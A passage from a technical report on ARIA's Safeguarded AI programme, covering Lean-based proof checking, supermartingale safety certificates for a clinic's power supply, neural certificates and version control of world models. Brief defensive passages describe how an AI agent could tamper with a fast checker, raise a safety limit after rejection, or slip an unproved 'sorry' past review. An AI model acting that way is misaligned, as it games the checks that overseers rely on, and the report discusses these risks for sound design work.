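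Lean also changes quickly, and new versions can break existing code. Its developers made 28 releases between August 2023 and March 2026, almost one a month. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, contained 208 changes, according to the language's reference manual (Lean, 2026). The release notes identify one of these, a change to a default setting for how Lean decides whether two types match, as the most likely to need attention when people move their code to the new version.

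New versions of Lean and Mathlib can break old proofs, which matters more to a power company than to a mathematician because a certificate for a substation may have to last for decades. The break is usually in the instructions from which Lean reconstructs the proof, and the theorem itself is still true. The company can keep the old version of Lean, or export the finished proof and store it with an independent checker. But it can't combine the old proof with newer parts of Mathlib until someone updates the proof.

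AI has made such updates much easier. De Moura describes a step in which Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used the AI tool Claude Code to change more than 10,000 lines across Mathlib. In any case, in its first years ARIA's language would probably change even faster than Lean does, while researchers are still settling its definitions. Instability is a good reason to freeze a small core language for long-lived certificates, and ARIA could do that inside Lean or outside it.

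### Which gaps need a different design

The requirements fall into two groups, depending on whether more mathematics would be enough.

| Requirement | What is missing | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes and differential equations | Content, where Mathlib has gaps | A library |
| Credal sets | Content | A library |
| Named unknowns | Rules for using names | An embedded language |
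| Joining and comparing systems | Content, and a convenient notation | A library of theorems and an embedded language |
| Models that people can edit and compare | A different form for models | An embedded language with a structured database |
| Many AI agents working at once | Infrastructure | A database and parallel checking |
| Networks with $10^8$ parameters | Efficient numerical storage | A separate file format and specialised checkers |

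This is a good case for a new modelling language, since a plain library of definitions and theorems would leave many of the requirements unmet. The case for a new general-purpose logic is much weaker, because an embedded language with its own database and a few fast checkers would meet most of the requirements and keep access to Mathlib. Only automatic handling of categorical conversions clearly favours a new type theory, and a careful choice of data format could remove much of that need.

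Embedding ties the language to Lean's logic. If researchers later found a type theory much better suited to joining systems, they would have to translate everything. This is a real risk, but a smaller one than rebuilding so much established mathematics. Engineers might also find an embedded language hard to use, because Lean's error messages can appear in terms unrelated to the system they are modelling, such as a battery, but better tools can solve this problem.

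ARIA's decision is easier to defend because most of the evidence for embedding is newer than the April 2024 call. Radix dates from 2026, as does an experiment in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help verify part of Move, a language for smart contracts. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

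Faster work of this kind would also help in building a separate language, but it would help more where the AI can start from an existing library. ARIA can still start from one, because a mathematical definition of its language does not require a particular implementation. The backend teams could write the first version of the semantics in Lean and move a component elsewhere only if Lean proves too slow or awkward for it.

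## Connecting the language to proof checkers

ARIA relies on an AI system to find safety proofs and a simple checker to accept or reject them. Machine learning makes mistakes, so ARIA told applicants that the AI system must provide a certificate or take part in an *interactive proof*, where the checker asks questions that a prover with a false claim would very probably get wrong.

Given enough time and memory, a tool such as PRISM can always determine whether the probability of harm is below a limit for a Markov chain with finitely many states. Logicians call such a problem *decidable*. ARIA's language is meant to express models that contain arbitrary programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. ARIA gives up decidability in exchange for a more expressive language, and accepts that the AI system may fail to find a proof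 of a true claim.

Engineers therefore learn very little from a failed search. The clinic's controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe for a reason the AI system did not find. A failed *check* is more useful, because the checker can often identify the state where the certificate fails. In its backend call, ARIA asks for counterexamples or informative error messages when a check fails.

### A 24-hour proof for the clinic

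The supermartingale that limits the clinic's daily risk of a blackout to 0.036 is small enough to check by hand. It relies on the hourly limit of 0.0015, which assumes that the grid and battery fail independently. Let $t$ be the number of hours that have passed, and let

$$V=\begin{cases}0.0015\,(24-t)&\text{while the power has stayed on}\\1&\text{after a blackout.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the power is on at hour $t$ and the probability of a blackout in the next hour is $q$. The expected next value of $V$ is $q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.0015\,(23-t)$. Subtracting the present value gives the expected change:

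$$q\,\big[1-0.0015\,(23-t)\big]-0.0015$$

The bracket is between 0.9655 and 1, and $q$ is at most 0.0015, so the change is never positive. After a blackout, $V$ stays at 1.

This has to hold for every distribution the model allows, and the failure probabilities of the grid and the battery can both vary within their ranges from hour to hour. The expected change is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so a checker needs to test only the ends of the ranges. There are four combinations for each hour, or 96 comparisons in total.

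Since $V$ starts at 0.036 and never rises in expectation, the daily limit follows, though it is slightly loose. If the hours are independent and each has the worst value, the probability is $1-0.9985^{24}$, or about 0.0354. An AI system could find a certificate that proves this smaller figure by replacing $0.0015\,(24-t)$ with $1-0.9985^{\,24-t}$.

The checker confirms only the 96 comparisons, and a theorem about supermartingales turns them into a limit on probability. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves a general version. A system that starts in state $x_0$ stays safe forever with probability at least $\epsilon$ if and only if some function $v$ meets four conditions:

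- $v(x_0)\le 1-\epsilon$;
- in every safe state, the expected next value of $v$ is no higher than its present value;
- $v\ge 1$ in every unsafe state;
- $v\ge 0$ everywhere.

To apply this to the clinic, the modeller adds the clock to the state and stops it after 24 hours, with $\epsilon=0.964$. Xue assumes one fixed distribution, with disturbances that are independent from step to step, so the theorem does not directly cover the clinic's ranges. The part that matters for safety, that a certificate guarantees the claim, extends easily because the same argument works whenever the inequality holds under every allowed distribution. The converse, that a certificate exists whenever the claim is true, is less helpful because the certificate in Xue's proof is the exact probability of failure from every state, which may be impossible to write down for a complicated system.

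The comparisons and the theorem cannot show that the real grid fails in at most 3 per cent of hours, or that its failures are independent of the battery's. Suppose the model includes the weather, and the grid and battery fail in a storm with probabilities 0.07 and 0.17. Then $q$ is 0.0119 during a storm, and the expected value of $V$ would rise by about 0.01 in the first hour. The checker would reject the certificate and could report the storm as a counterexample. The checker would accept the same certificate if the modeller left out the weather.

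### The formats on ARIA's list

In February 2025, ARIA named seven kinds of proof that the backend might handle. They differ in what they prove and in what a user has to trust.

| Format | What an accepted proof shows | What users must trust besides the checker |
|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB with Alethe | A formula has no solution | That the formula covers every possible violation |
| eRHL | A bound on an expected value that compares two random programs | The soundness of the logic, and that the programs match the real systems |
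| Neural barrier certificates | The probability of leaving the safe states is below a limit | The general theorem, and any solver used in the check |
| Certificates of positivity | A polynomial is never negative in some region | That the polynomial expresses the safety claim |
| Branch-and-bound certificates | A claim holds in every case of a complete list | The rule used to bound each case |
| Lean 4 language server | Any theorem that Lean can state | The definitions, and any extra axioms |
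| New systems from the theory work | Depends on the system | A proof that its rules are sound |

SMT-LIB is a standard language for writing problems for SMT solvers. Alethe is a format for recording, step by step, how a solver found that a formula has no solution. For the clinic's first hour, the problem is whether any $q\le 0.0015$ gives $0.9655\,q>0.0015$. The key step of the proof can be to multiply the first inequality by 0.9655, which gives $0.9655\,q\le 0.00144825$ and contradicts the second. The checker only has to do the multiplication, although a realistic proof may contain thousands of such steps.

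A certificate of positivity is usually a polynomial rewritten as a sum of squares. The stability proof for the clinic's inverter relied on the claim that $-2x^2+2xa$ is at most $a^2-x^2$. The difference between the two is $x^2-2xa+a^2=(x-a)^2$, which can't be negative. A checker expands the square and compares the coefficients. Programs that search for squares usually work with rounded numbers, so someone has to convert their output to exact fractions before the check.

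Branch-and-bound suits neural networks because many are made of simple pieces. Suppose a tiny controller draws $\max(0,x)-x/2$ kilowatts from the battery, where $x$ is between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that it never draws more than half a kilowatt. Bounding the two terms separately gives a limit of 1.5, which is too weak. Splitting the range at zero reduces the formula to $-x/2$ on one side and $x/2$ on the other, and each is at most 0.5. However, the number of cases can double with every unit in the network, so 50 units may need more than a thousand trillion cases.

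eRHL is a logic for comparing two random programs. It looks like a natural fit for Dalrymple's sample specification, which compares the AI controller with one that does nothing, but there is a trap. An eRHL proof may pair the random outcomes of the two programs in whatever way gives the best bound. In the earlier example, the patient came to harm in 350 of a million draws with the AI and in 2,300 without it. If the proof pairs all 350 with draws that also end in harm without the AI, the AI appears to cause no harm, although the true figure was 50. Both controllers have to face the same outage and the same weather. The modeller must therefore draw these once and give them to both programs as inputs.

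The Lean server handles the widest range of claims, since Lean can state all of these. A user still has to check which axioms a proof depends on, because a Lean file can assume the result it is supposed to prove.

The list is likely to change. ARIA's 2024 theory call also included bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output layer by layer. The software will probably also have to combine formats within a single proof. For the clinic, an SMT solver could supply the 96 comparisons as Alethe proofs, while the theorem about supermartingales is better suited to Lean. The final claim is justified only if the comparisons proved in Alethe are exactly those the Lean theorem requires.

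### How a new language can reach Lean

The most direct way to connect the language to a proof checker is to translate the model and the safety claim into Lean and construct the whole proof there. Lean's kernel then checks every step. This works well for general theorems but is slow for certificates that contain millions of arithmetic steps.

A program can also *replay* a certificate, for example by turning each step of an Alethe proof into a step of a Lean proof. Nobody has to trust this program, because Lean's kernel rejects the result if the program makes a mistake in the reasoning. Long certificates still produce long Lean proofs.

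When there are many certificates to check, it is better to prove a checker correct once. An engineer writes a Lean function that takes the failure ranges and $V$, makes the 96 comparisons and returns "yes" or "no". The engineer then proves in Lean that if the function returns "yes", the probability of a blackout is at most the starting value of $V$. For the next clinic, Lean only has to run the function. Lean's kernel can run it, which is slow, or Lean can run a compiled version, but then users must also trust Lean's compiler.

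All three methods are still vulnerable to translation errors, of which confused units are only one kind. Suppose the translator swaps the ends of the grid's range, so that the failure probability must be at least 0.03 and at most 0.01. No number satisfies both conditions, so no distribution is allowed. Any statement about *every* allowed distribution is then vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof that the probability of a blackout is zero.

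Requiring a proof that at least one distribution is allowed would catch this error, but not all others. If the translator turns "for every allowed distribution" into "for some allowed distribution", the proof can use the best values in both ranges. The hourly probability is then 0.0002, and Lean will accept a valid proof that the daily probability is at most 24 × 0.0002 = 0.0048, although the correct limit is 7.5 times higher.

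Engineers could test a translator on models they know are unsafe, such as a clinic with no battery, and see whether the proof checker accepts a "proof" of safety. A stronger remedy is to prove that the translator preserves meaning, but this requires an exact mathematical definition of its source language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard for questions about neural networks, has one. Its syntax and semantics are written in the proof assistant Agda, which exposes ambiguities that are hard to spot in prose. The definition that ARIA wants from its theory teams could serve the same purpose if they write it in a form a proof assistant can check.

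### Vehicle, a language that already does this

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a working language for neural-network specifications that connects to proof assistants. According to its project list, ARIA now funds two of the language's designers, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, for a theory project on logic for verified machine learning.

Engineers write requirements in units such as metres, while a neural network usually works with rescaled numbers that people can't interpret. Proof assistants work well for proofs about the physical system, and specialised solvers for proofs about the network. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to join the two kinds of proof. Engineers usually write the requirement three times, for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the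 versions agree. The Vehicle tool generates all three versions from one specification.

Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. A neural network receives the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, and it outputs a change $c$ in the car's sideways velocity. The safety proof needs only one fact about the network. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

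$$|c+2x-y|<1.25.$$

In other words, the network must stay close to the rule $c=y-2x$. With a perfect sensor and a steady wind, this rule would put the car exactly in the centre at the next step. The wind can push the car at most 1 metre off centre, the error in the current reading at most 0.5 (because the rule doubles it), the error in the previous reading at most 0.25, and the network's departure from the rule less than 1.25. The total is less than 3 metres, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at the following step, and the car never leaves the road.

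A solver called Marabou checks the inequality for the trained network, and Agda checks the rest of the proof. Agda never processes the network's weights, because the exported file declares the network as an unknown function and calls Vehicle to check whether the inequality holds. Vehicle looks up the result in a stored record. The record includes a *hash* of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does, so the old proof fails if someone retrains the network.

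Agda therefore verifies the argument about the car but relies on Vehicle and Marabou for the claim about the network. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translations for training and for the solver are sound, but not the translation to proof assistants. Vehicle also assumes that networks compute with exact real numbers, when in practice they use rounded ones. The rounding errors are tiny, but they could matter for a network that only just satisfies the inequality.

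*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects Vehicle to three more proof assistants: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Each connection took fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler, plus a library in the proof assistant, while the links to training software and solvers took more than 60,000 lines. Vehicle still has no connection to Lean, but adding one is probably a modest job because Lean's logic is similar to Rocq's.

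Both exports assume the network's property without proof. The Rocq export declares it as an axiom, while the Isabelle/HOL export states it as an assumption of the theorems that use it. The Isabelle approach would suit ARIA better, because an auditor can see what a theorem depends on by reading its statement.

The 2026 work also includes a harder proof about a medical device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from five measurements of the patient, and differential equations describe the drug's concentration. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq that the device is safe over an unlimited time, which they believe is the first result of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. The proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 different items from existing libraries, which is more evidence for building on an established library. Agda would have been a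 poor choice because its standard library does not include the real numbers.

Vehicle still does less than ARIA wants. Its car and dosing device examples use worst-case limits rather than probabilities. It also treats the network as a black box, which ARIA specifically wanted to avoid in its 2024 call. Daggitt and colleagues reply that they know of no practical case where a proof about the whole system needs the network's internal structure. They seem right for now. In 2024, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers could handle networks with up to millions.

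The need to trust Marabou may be easier to remove. Imandra has a verified checker that can import and check Marabou's neural-network proofs, and Vehicle's developers plan to use it. Marabou could then remain an untrusted search program, as ARIA's division of labour requires.

### Certificates that a neural network learns

The clinic's $V$ has a simple formula, but people may be unable to write one for a system with dozens of interacting variables. Researchers therefore train neural networks to serve as certificates. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) distinguishes the certificate from the *proof rule*, the list of conditions it must meet. The rule comes from a theorem such as Xue's, so bad training can't make it false.

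The training usually runs in a loop. A program samples runs of the system and adjusts the network until the conditions hold on all the samples. A solver then looks for any state where they fail. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate.

Some of the best results are for computer chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA helped to fund, verified properties such as "the buffer is full again and again, and empty again and again". Its certificates are *ranking functions*. To prove that the buffer keeps becoming full, a neural network assigns a number to each state, and the number must drop at every step while the buffer isn't full. The numbers have a lowest possible value, so the buffer must eventually fill.

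They compared their method with other tools on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours per task:

| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Best commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 |

The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons. In under eight minutes per task, the method completed as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. But it failed on all ten versions of a video controller, because the training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten. The 194 tasks are variants of only ten designs, so the totals depend a good deal on which designs the researchers chose.

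In these tests, training a neural certificate was faster than checking it on 97 per cent of tasks, and ten times faster on 46 per cent, although Ammann describes such certificates as far easier to check than to find. The certificates still saved time overall, because checking one was easier than solving the original problem without it. But the check was a search by an SMT solver, which is a large and complicated program. For the trusted part to stay small, the solver would have to output a proof in a format such as Alethe, so that a simpler program could check it.

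Results for systems with random behaviour have been more modest. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained controllers to cross a square building with nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed every move. They trained each controller alongside a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a certificate for reaching a target while avoiding danger. A single controller trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not prove any guarantee for it. They then split the route into trips between rooms, allowed up to four hours to train and verify a controller for each trip, and verified a complete route of three trips.

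The guarantees for individual trips included 57.7, 72.3 and 75.1 per cent. Guarantees multiply along a route, so three trips at 75 per cent each would give 42 per cent for the whole route. That falls far short of a one-in-ten-thousand limit on harm, even though the system had only two coordinates and known equations.

Žikelić and colleagues also found a way to prove a tighter limit on the probability of failure from the same certificate. Suppose $V$ starts at 1 or less and is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state. The usual theorem limits the probability of failure to $1/\lambda$, or 1 per cent for $\lambda=100$. If $V$ can rise only a little at each step, the system needs many steps to reach an unsafe state, and $V$ tends to shrink during each of them. Accounting for this reduced the limit to about 0.13 per cent in their example. The improvement wouldn't help the clinic, where a blackout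 takes $V$ to 1 in a single step.

Researchers have since extended the theory to more kinds of claim. Abate lists supermartingale rules for safety, reaching a goal, and patterns that must recur forever, along with theorems showing that suitable certificates exist. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers recurring patterns, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers decision models with unknown parameters, which is close to the clinic's situation. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns certificates that software monitors while the system runs. That could help with the clinic's assumptions, since a monitor can detect if the grid starts failing more often than the model allows.

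### Checking in parallel

The parallel checking that Ammann wants would let many AI agents propose proof steps at once and have them checked almost immediately. The checker might run on the same machines as the AI model.

Certificates are well suited to parallel checking. The clinic's 96 comparisons don't depend on one another, so 96 processors could each do one. The cases in a branch-and-bound proof are also independent of one another.

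Faster checking can mean less exact arithmetic. ARIA's 2024 call suggested running the checks on graphics processors, which are fastest with rounded numbers. In the clinic's last hour, with both failure probabilities at their worst, the expected change in $V$ is exactly zero, so a rounding error could determine whether the check passes or fails. An AI system can avoid this by leaving a margin. If it uses 0.0016 instead of 0.0015 in the formula for $V$, the expected fall in $V$ is at least 0.0001 every hour, far more than any likely rounding error. This raises the limit for the day from 0.036 to 0.0384. The certificate would still have to include a proof that the margin exceeds the rounding error.

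Splitting up the work also creates new ways for a false proof to get through. If 95 comparisons succeed and the software loses the last one, nothing has been proved, so a program must confirm that every piece arrived and refers to the same version of the model. Proofs can also be circular. One agent may prove theorem A by assuming theorem B while another proves B by assuming A, and each proof passes when checked separately. The clinic's battery and air conditioner could safely rely on each other's guarantees because each guarantee at one moment supports the other at the next, but two theorems that simply assume each other prove nothing. A kernel that checks theorems in sequence prevents this because each theorem can use only earlier ones. A parallel system needs a separate check for loops, which is simple and fast, but users must trust it too.

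Running the checker beside the AI model also raises a security problem, because an agent that can change the checker could make it accept an invalid proof. The sensible design would probably use the fast checker only as a filter during the search. A small, slower checker that the agents can't modify would then examine the finished certificate, and a regulator or a customer could repeat the check with their own software. Mistakes in the fast checker would waste time but could not let an unsafe controller pass.

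This would leave human readers as the bottleneck. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search grows. A faster checker might accept thousands of certificates in a day, but someone would still have to find out whether the clinic's grid fails in no more than 3 per cent of hours.

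## Storing and revising models with their proofs

If the clinic's engineers find that the grid fails more often than they assumed, they must change the model, and a certificate for the old model doesn't cover the new one. People and AI agents may make thousands of such changes, often at the same time. A *version control* system keeps every version, records who changed what, and merges changes made separately. Most programmers use Git, which works best with plain text files.

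ARIA treats version control as part of the language. Ammann asks the theory teams for a definition that includes a way to save models and track their versions. The first requirement in ARIA's backend call is a distributed version control system for models and specifications, built on principles from database theory. Software can compare two models sensibly only if it can identify their parts, which depends on how the language defines a model.

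### What a comparison of text misses

Suppose a file lists the clinic's components, one per line. One engineer adds a line for a second battery, while another adds a column for the date of each measurement. The new column changes every line, so Git reports a conflict where the new battery was added, even though only the second battery's date is undecided. The Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory, uses a similar example in *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024).

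Storing a model as text can also make it look different when its meaning hasn't changed. Lynch (2023) points out in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* that many models keep their meaning when someone relabels their parts. If a program saves the clinic's components in a new order, Git may show dozens of changed lines.

Sometimes the merged text isn't a valid model. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS*, a newsletter from a software research lab in ARIA's programme, describes this problem in the game engine Godot. Godot saves its scenes as text, but Git ignores the links between their parts, so a merge can produce a project that no longer opens.

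A useful history would also explain each change. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) gives an example of a good entry, which records that Eve changed a constant from 3.0 to 5.0 on Thursday because of new measurements and links to the lab log. Readers of a result should be able to find out which assumptions it depends on and who made them. The clinic's assumption of independence is especially easy to overlook in a list of changed lines, because a string diagram shows it only as a missing connection.

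### Two safe edits that are unsafe together

If the battery and the grid fail independently, the clinic's worst-case failure rate is the product of their upper failure rates. The hourly limit is 0.002. One engineer raises the battery's upper rate from 0.05 to 0.06. Another, starting from the same version, raises the grid's from 0.03 to 0.035.

| Version | Grid, upper rate | Battery, upper rate | Blackout, worst case |
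|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Battery edit only | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0018 |
| Grid edit only | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.00175 |
| Both edits | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.0021 |

Each edit is safe on its own, and each engineer can prove it. But if the two rates are in separate files, Git merges the edits without a warning, and the merged model breaks the limit. The original model had a margin of 0.0005. The battery edit uses 0.0003 and the grid edit uses 0.00025, for a total of 0.00055 before counting the small extra amount from multiplying the two increases.

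Storing the model as structured data doesn't solve this by itself. The history would be clearer, because it would show a change to the battery's failure rate instead of a changed line. But the edits would still merge because they affect different parts, so someone has to check the limit again on the merged model. Database engineers call this problem *write skew*, in which two users read the same data and each make a change that is valid on its own, but the changes together break a rule.

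The certificate for the whole day contains the hourly figure 0.0015, which one engineer would replace with 0.0018 and the other with 0.00175. Git would report a conflict, but neither number is right, because the merged model needs at least 0.0021 in the formula used so far. If someone resolves the conflict by keeping the larger number, the checker will reject the certificate. Using 0.0021 raises the limit for the day from 0.036 to 24 × 0.0021 = 0.0504.

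### What ARIA wants the storage system to do

With the structured storage that Ammann proposes, an AI agent could ask for every component that depends on the weather without searching through text. Agents could create branches to try out ideas, and the system would keep both failed and successful attempts. If a merge failed, the system would identify the broken constraint, which in the example is the limit of 0.002.

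Ammann also wants the system to be able to require a proof before it accepts a change. Ordinary databases do something similar when they reject an order from a customer who doesn't exist. The clinic's battery edit would arrive with a proof that 0.03 × 0.06 is at most 0.002, and the system would accept it. The grid edit would arrive next, with a proof that 0.035 × 0.05 is at most 0.002. That proof is correct, but it applies to an outdated version. The system must check the limit against the current version, where the product is 0.0021, and reject the edit.

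This protection fails if an agent can raise the limit to 0.003 whenever the system rejects its edit. ARIA therefore asks for flexible permissions in its backend call, and Ink & Switch are developing an access system called Keyhive. The clinic could let engineers and agents change the failure rates but allow only a regulator to change the limit.

Rechecking everything after each edit would be slow, so Ammann wants incremental checking. A new failure rate for the battery affects the blackout limit, but not the proof that the air conditioner keeps the room below 30 degrees. For this to work, the system has to record which parts of the model each proof uses.

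The last of these aims is harder to combine with the others. Each agent would work on its own copy of the data and exchange changes later, so that thousands of agents would not have to wait for one another. The programme's shared platform, GAIOS, does this with Automerge, a library that keeps the full history of a document. According to Automerge, all copies converge on the same result after they reconnect, even if their edits overlapped. But the merged result can still be unsafe. Since the two edits change different values, a merge would keep both, and every copy would have a worst case of 0.0021.

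Ammann lists local copies and proof-checked writes side by side without explaining how to reconcile them. One way would be to treat local changes as drafts and check them in order before they enter an official version. Another would be to divide the safety margin in advance. If the grid team may go up to 0.033 and the battery team up to 0.06, the product is at most 0.00198, so both can edit within those limits without consulting each other. This is an assume-guarantee contract applied to editing. But the system would reject a grid rate of 0.035 even if the battery team never used its full allowance.

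### Why not Git and lockfiles?

In a May 2024 mailing list post, *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) asked why the programme couldn't use existing tools. Dougherty thought Git might be enough if combined with lockfiles like those of Nix, a tool for building software reproducibly. A *lockfile* records the exact version of every library a project uses, including the libraries those libraries need.

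Lockfiles can run into contradictory requirements. For example, one package may need a library version above 15 and another a version below 14. Nix avoids this by letting each package keep its own copy of the library, and users can force packages to share a copy.

Separate copies are riskier in a world model. If the grid and battery models each had their own version of the weather model, the combined clinic model could contain two independent storms, and the software's analysis would leave out the danger of one storm disabling both the grid and the battery. The modeller would have to make them share one weather model, which Nix allows but doesn't do by default.

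Dougherty also relayed an objection from Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Some models take in live data, such as a feed of inflation figures, and a lockfile doesn't record which value the model used at a particular moment. To reproduce last Tuesday's result for the clinic, an engineer would need the outage data as it stood then, as well as the right version of the code.

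Owen Lynch, then a researcher at the Topos Institute, replied that he hoped ARIA would start with Nix. He saw problems with stopping there, because differences between lines of text may mean little for a model and Git repositories are too coarse for tracking individual parts. Dougherty largely agreed but thought a first prototype didn't need to solve these problems. Lynch wanted work on the theory to start early, because a poor design would become a "*huge* albatross" by the second or third version. He also saw value in building the first version without new theory, as a baseline for comparison.

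That seems the right approach. The merge example suggests two measures for a new system, which should catch more unsafe merges or report fewer false conflicts than Git followed by a full recheck of every proof.

### Models as linked tables

Dalrymple suggested in the discussion that models be represented as *attributed C-sets*, or "acsets". An acset is a small database held in a program's memory, whose mathematical definition lets the same software handle many kinds of model. Patterson, Lynch and Fairbanks (2021) developed acsets in *Categorical Data Structures for Technical Computing* as a common form for graphs and tables of data.

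The clinic could have one table for its boxes and another for its wires. Each row in the wire table gives the box where the wire starts and the box where it ends, while the box table has a column for the upper failure rate. The *schema*, or plan of the tables, is

$$\text{Wire}\;\rightrightarrows\;\text{Box}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Number}$$

where the two arrows on the left stand for "start" and "end", and the arrow on the right stands for the failure rate.

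In mathematical terms, the schema is a category and the acset is a functor from it to sets. The functor assigns a set of rows to "Wire", another to "Box", and a function to each arrow. "Number" always stands for the same set of numbers. Following one arrow and then another also gives a function, such as the one that takes a wire to the failure rate of the box where the wire starts.

Patterson and colleagues distinguish between *combinatorial* data, which records how things connect, and *attribute* data, which has a meaning outside the model. Renumbering a model's boxes doesn't change the model as long as the wires still point to the right ones, but replacing an attribute value of 0.05 with 0.06 does. A comparison tool that uses this distinction can ignore the first kind of edit and report the second. Patterson and colleagues report that their general approach runs at a speed comparable to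 that of specialised graph software.

In the same theory, a *pushout* merges two versions of a model by joining them along what they have in common. If one engineer adds a generator and another adds a second battery, the pushout contains both. But Lynch notes that if two people each add a new item to the same model, the merge can contain two items even if they meant the same one. For example, if both engineers record the clinic's one new generator, the merged model has two generators and makes the clinic look safer than it is. Permanent identifiers help only if both engineers use the same identifier.

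To handle deletions, Dalrymple suggested describing a change as a span, with the part that both versions share in the middle. One side shows what the editor deleted, and the other shows what the editor added. Changing a number is awkward in this form because maps between acsets have to preserve attributes. If a battery's failure rate changes from 0.05 to 0.06, the two versions don't count as the same box, and the change looks like removing one battery and adding another. Dalrymple proposed attaching notes to the span to explain the intended change. A modeller could also put failure rates in a separate table, so that the edit replaces only the rate.

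Dalrymple acknowledged that this still compares the form of models, not their meaning. A more sophisticated merge could rewrite both versions into equivalent forms until they fit together, but Dalrymple doubted that the programme would need it. It wouldn't help with the clinic's two edits, because they already fit together and their problem is the limit.

Acsets also have trouble with nested structures. In *Structured Version Control via Combinatorial Data Structures*, a talk prepared for ARIA's December 2023 workshop, Lynch (2023) noted that a plain acset has no place for the name of the whole model and can't directly store recursive data, such as a formula that contains smaller formulas. Lynch proposed a type theory in which the type of a piece of data determines how to compare and merge it.

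The Topos Institute's 2024 proposal develops this idea in Narya, an experimental proof assistant. A change to a pair, for example, is a pair of changes, one for each component. A merge is a square made of four changes, where two lead away from a common starting version and two bring the results back together. Narya lacked a feature that the scheme needs, so the proposal was a research plan rather than working software.

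### CatColab

The most visible modelling software from this work is CatColab, which the Topos Institute develops with support from ARIA. Several people can edit a model at the same time in a web browser. They choose a "logic", such as Petri nets or diagrams of causes and effects, and the software offers the kinds of parts that the logic allows.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (January 2026) introduced Petri nets and three ways to analyse them. Users can simulate average behaviour with differential equations, simulate individual random events, or check whether the system can reach a given state from its starting point. One example models how a bacterium turns glucose into lactate.

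Version 0.4 also lets users build some kinds of model from copies of smaller ones. A user can write a general model of predators and prey once, then use it for foxes and rabbits and again for rabbits and grass, with the rabbits shared between the two copies. By June, this kind of sharing worked in every logic, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026). Version 0.6 also added systems of polynomial differential equations and a time-stamped history that lets users return to earlier versions. It was still the latest release on the institute's list of posts in early November 2026.

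An engineer could use CatColab to draw the clinic's repair crews as a Petri net and describe the battery's charge with a differential equation. The reachability check could show whether a blackout is possible, but not how likely it is. The release announcements mention no way to enter a range of probabilities such as [0.02, 0.05], attach a safety certificate, or reject an edit that lacks a proof. They describe undo and redo, but not branching and merging. CatColab therefore covers only the first part of ARIA's workflow, which is writing and exploring models.

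Related work on spreadsheets comes closer to checked writes. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, a 2026 essay about ARIA-supported work on CatColab, uses a large sample of US airline tickets. Each ticket covers one or more journeys, and each journey one or more flights. The data lists each flight's ticket directly, and this should match the ticket found by looking up the flight's journey and then that journey's ticket. A language model can suggest rules like this, and a type checker tests them against the data. Many of the rules held, but not all.

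However, these rules are much easier to check than a limit on the probability of a blackout, because the type checker can go through the rows one by one.

### What Lean already offers

A team could catch the clinic's unsafe merge today with Lean and Git. Suppose one Lean file defines the grid's upper rate, another the battery's, and a third contains a theorem that their product is at most 0.002. After the merge, the product is 0.0021, so Lean rejects the proof. The team only has to have Lean check the *merged* files before the change becomes official. Software called a merge queue does this, and Mathlib's contributors have long relied on one.

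| ARIA's aim | What Lean and ordinary tools offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Structured storage | Lean turns source text into structured expressions | A shared database of models, since people exchange text |
| Branching and merging | Git branches, merged line by line | Merges that follow the structure of the model |
| Writes only with a valid proof | A merge queue that checks the combined version | Little, if the queue also rejects unfinished proofs and new axioms |
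| Incremental checking | Lean's build tool reuses results for unaffected files | Reuse at the level of single components |
| Local copies | Every Git user has a full copy | Automatic exchange of small changes |

The condition about unfinished proofs matters because Lean lets users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and gives only a warning. This is convenient while someone is working on a proof, but an AI agent could use it to get an unproved change accepted.

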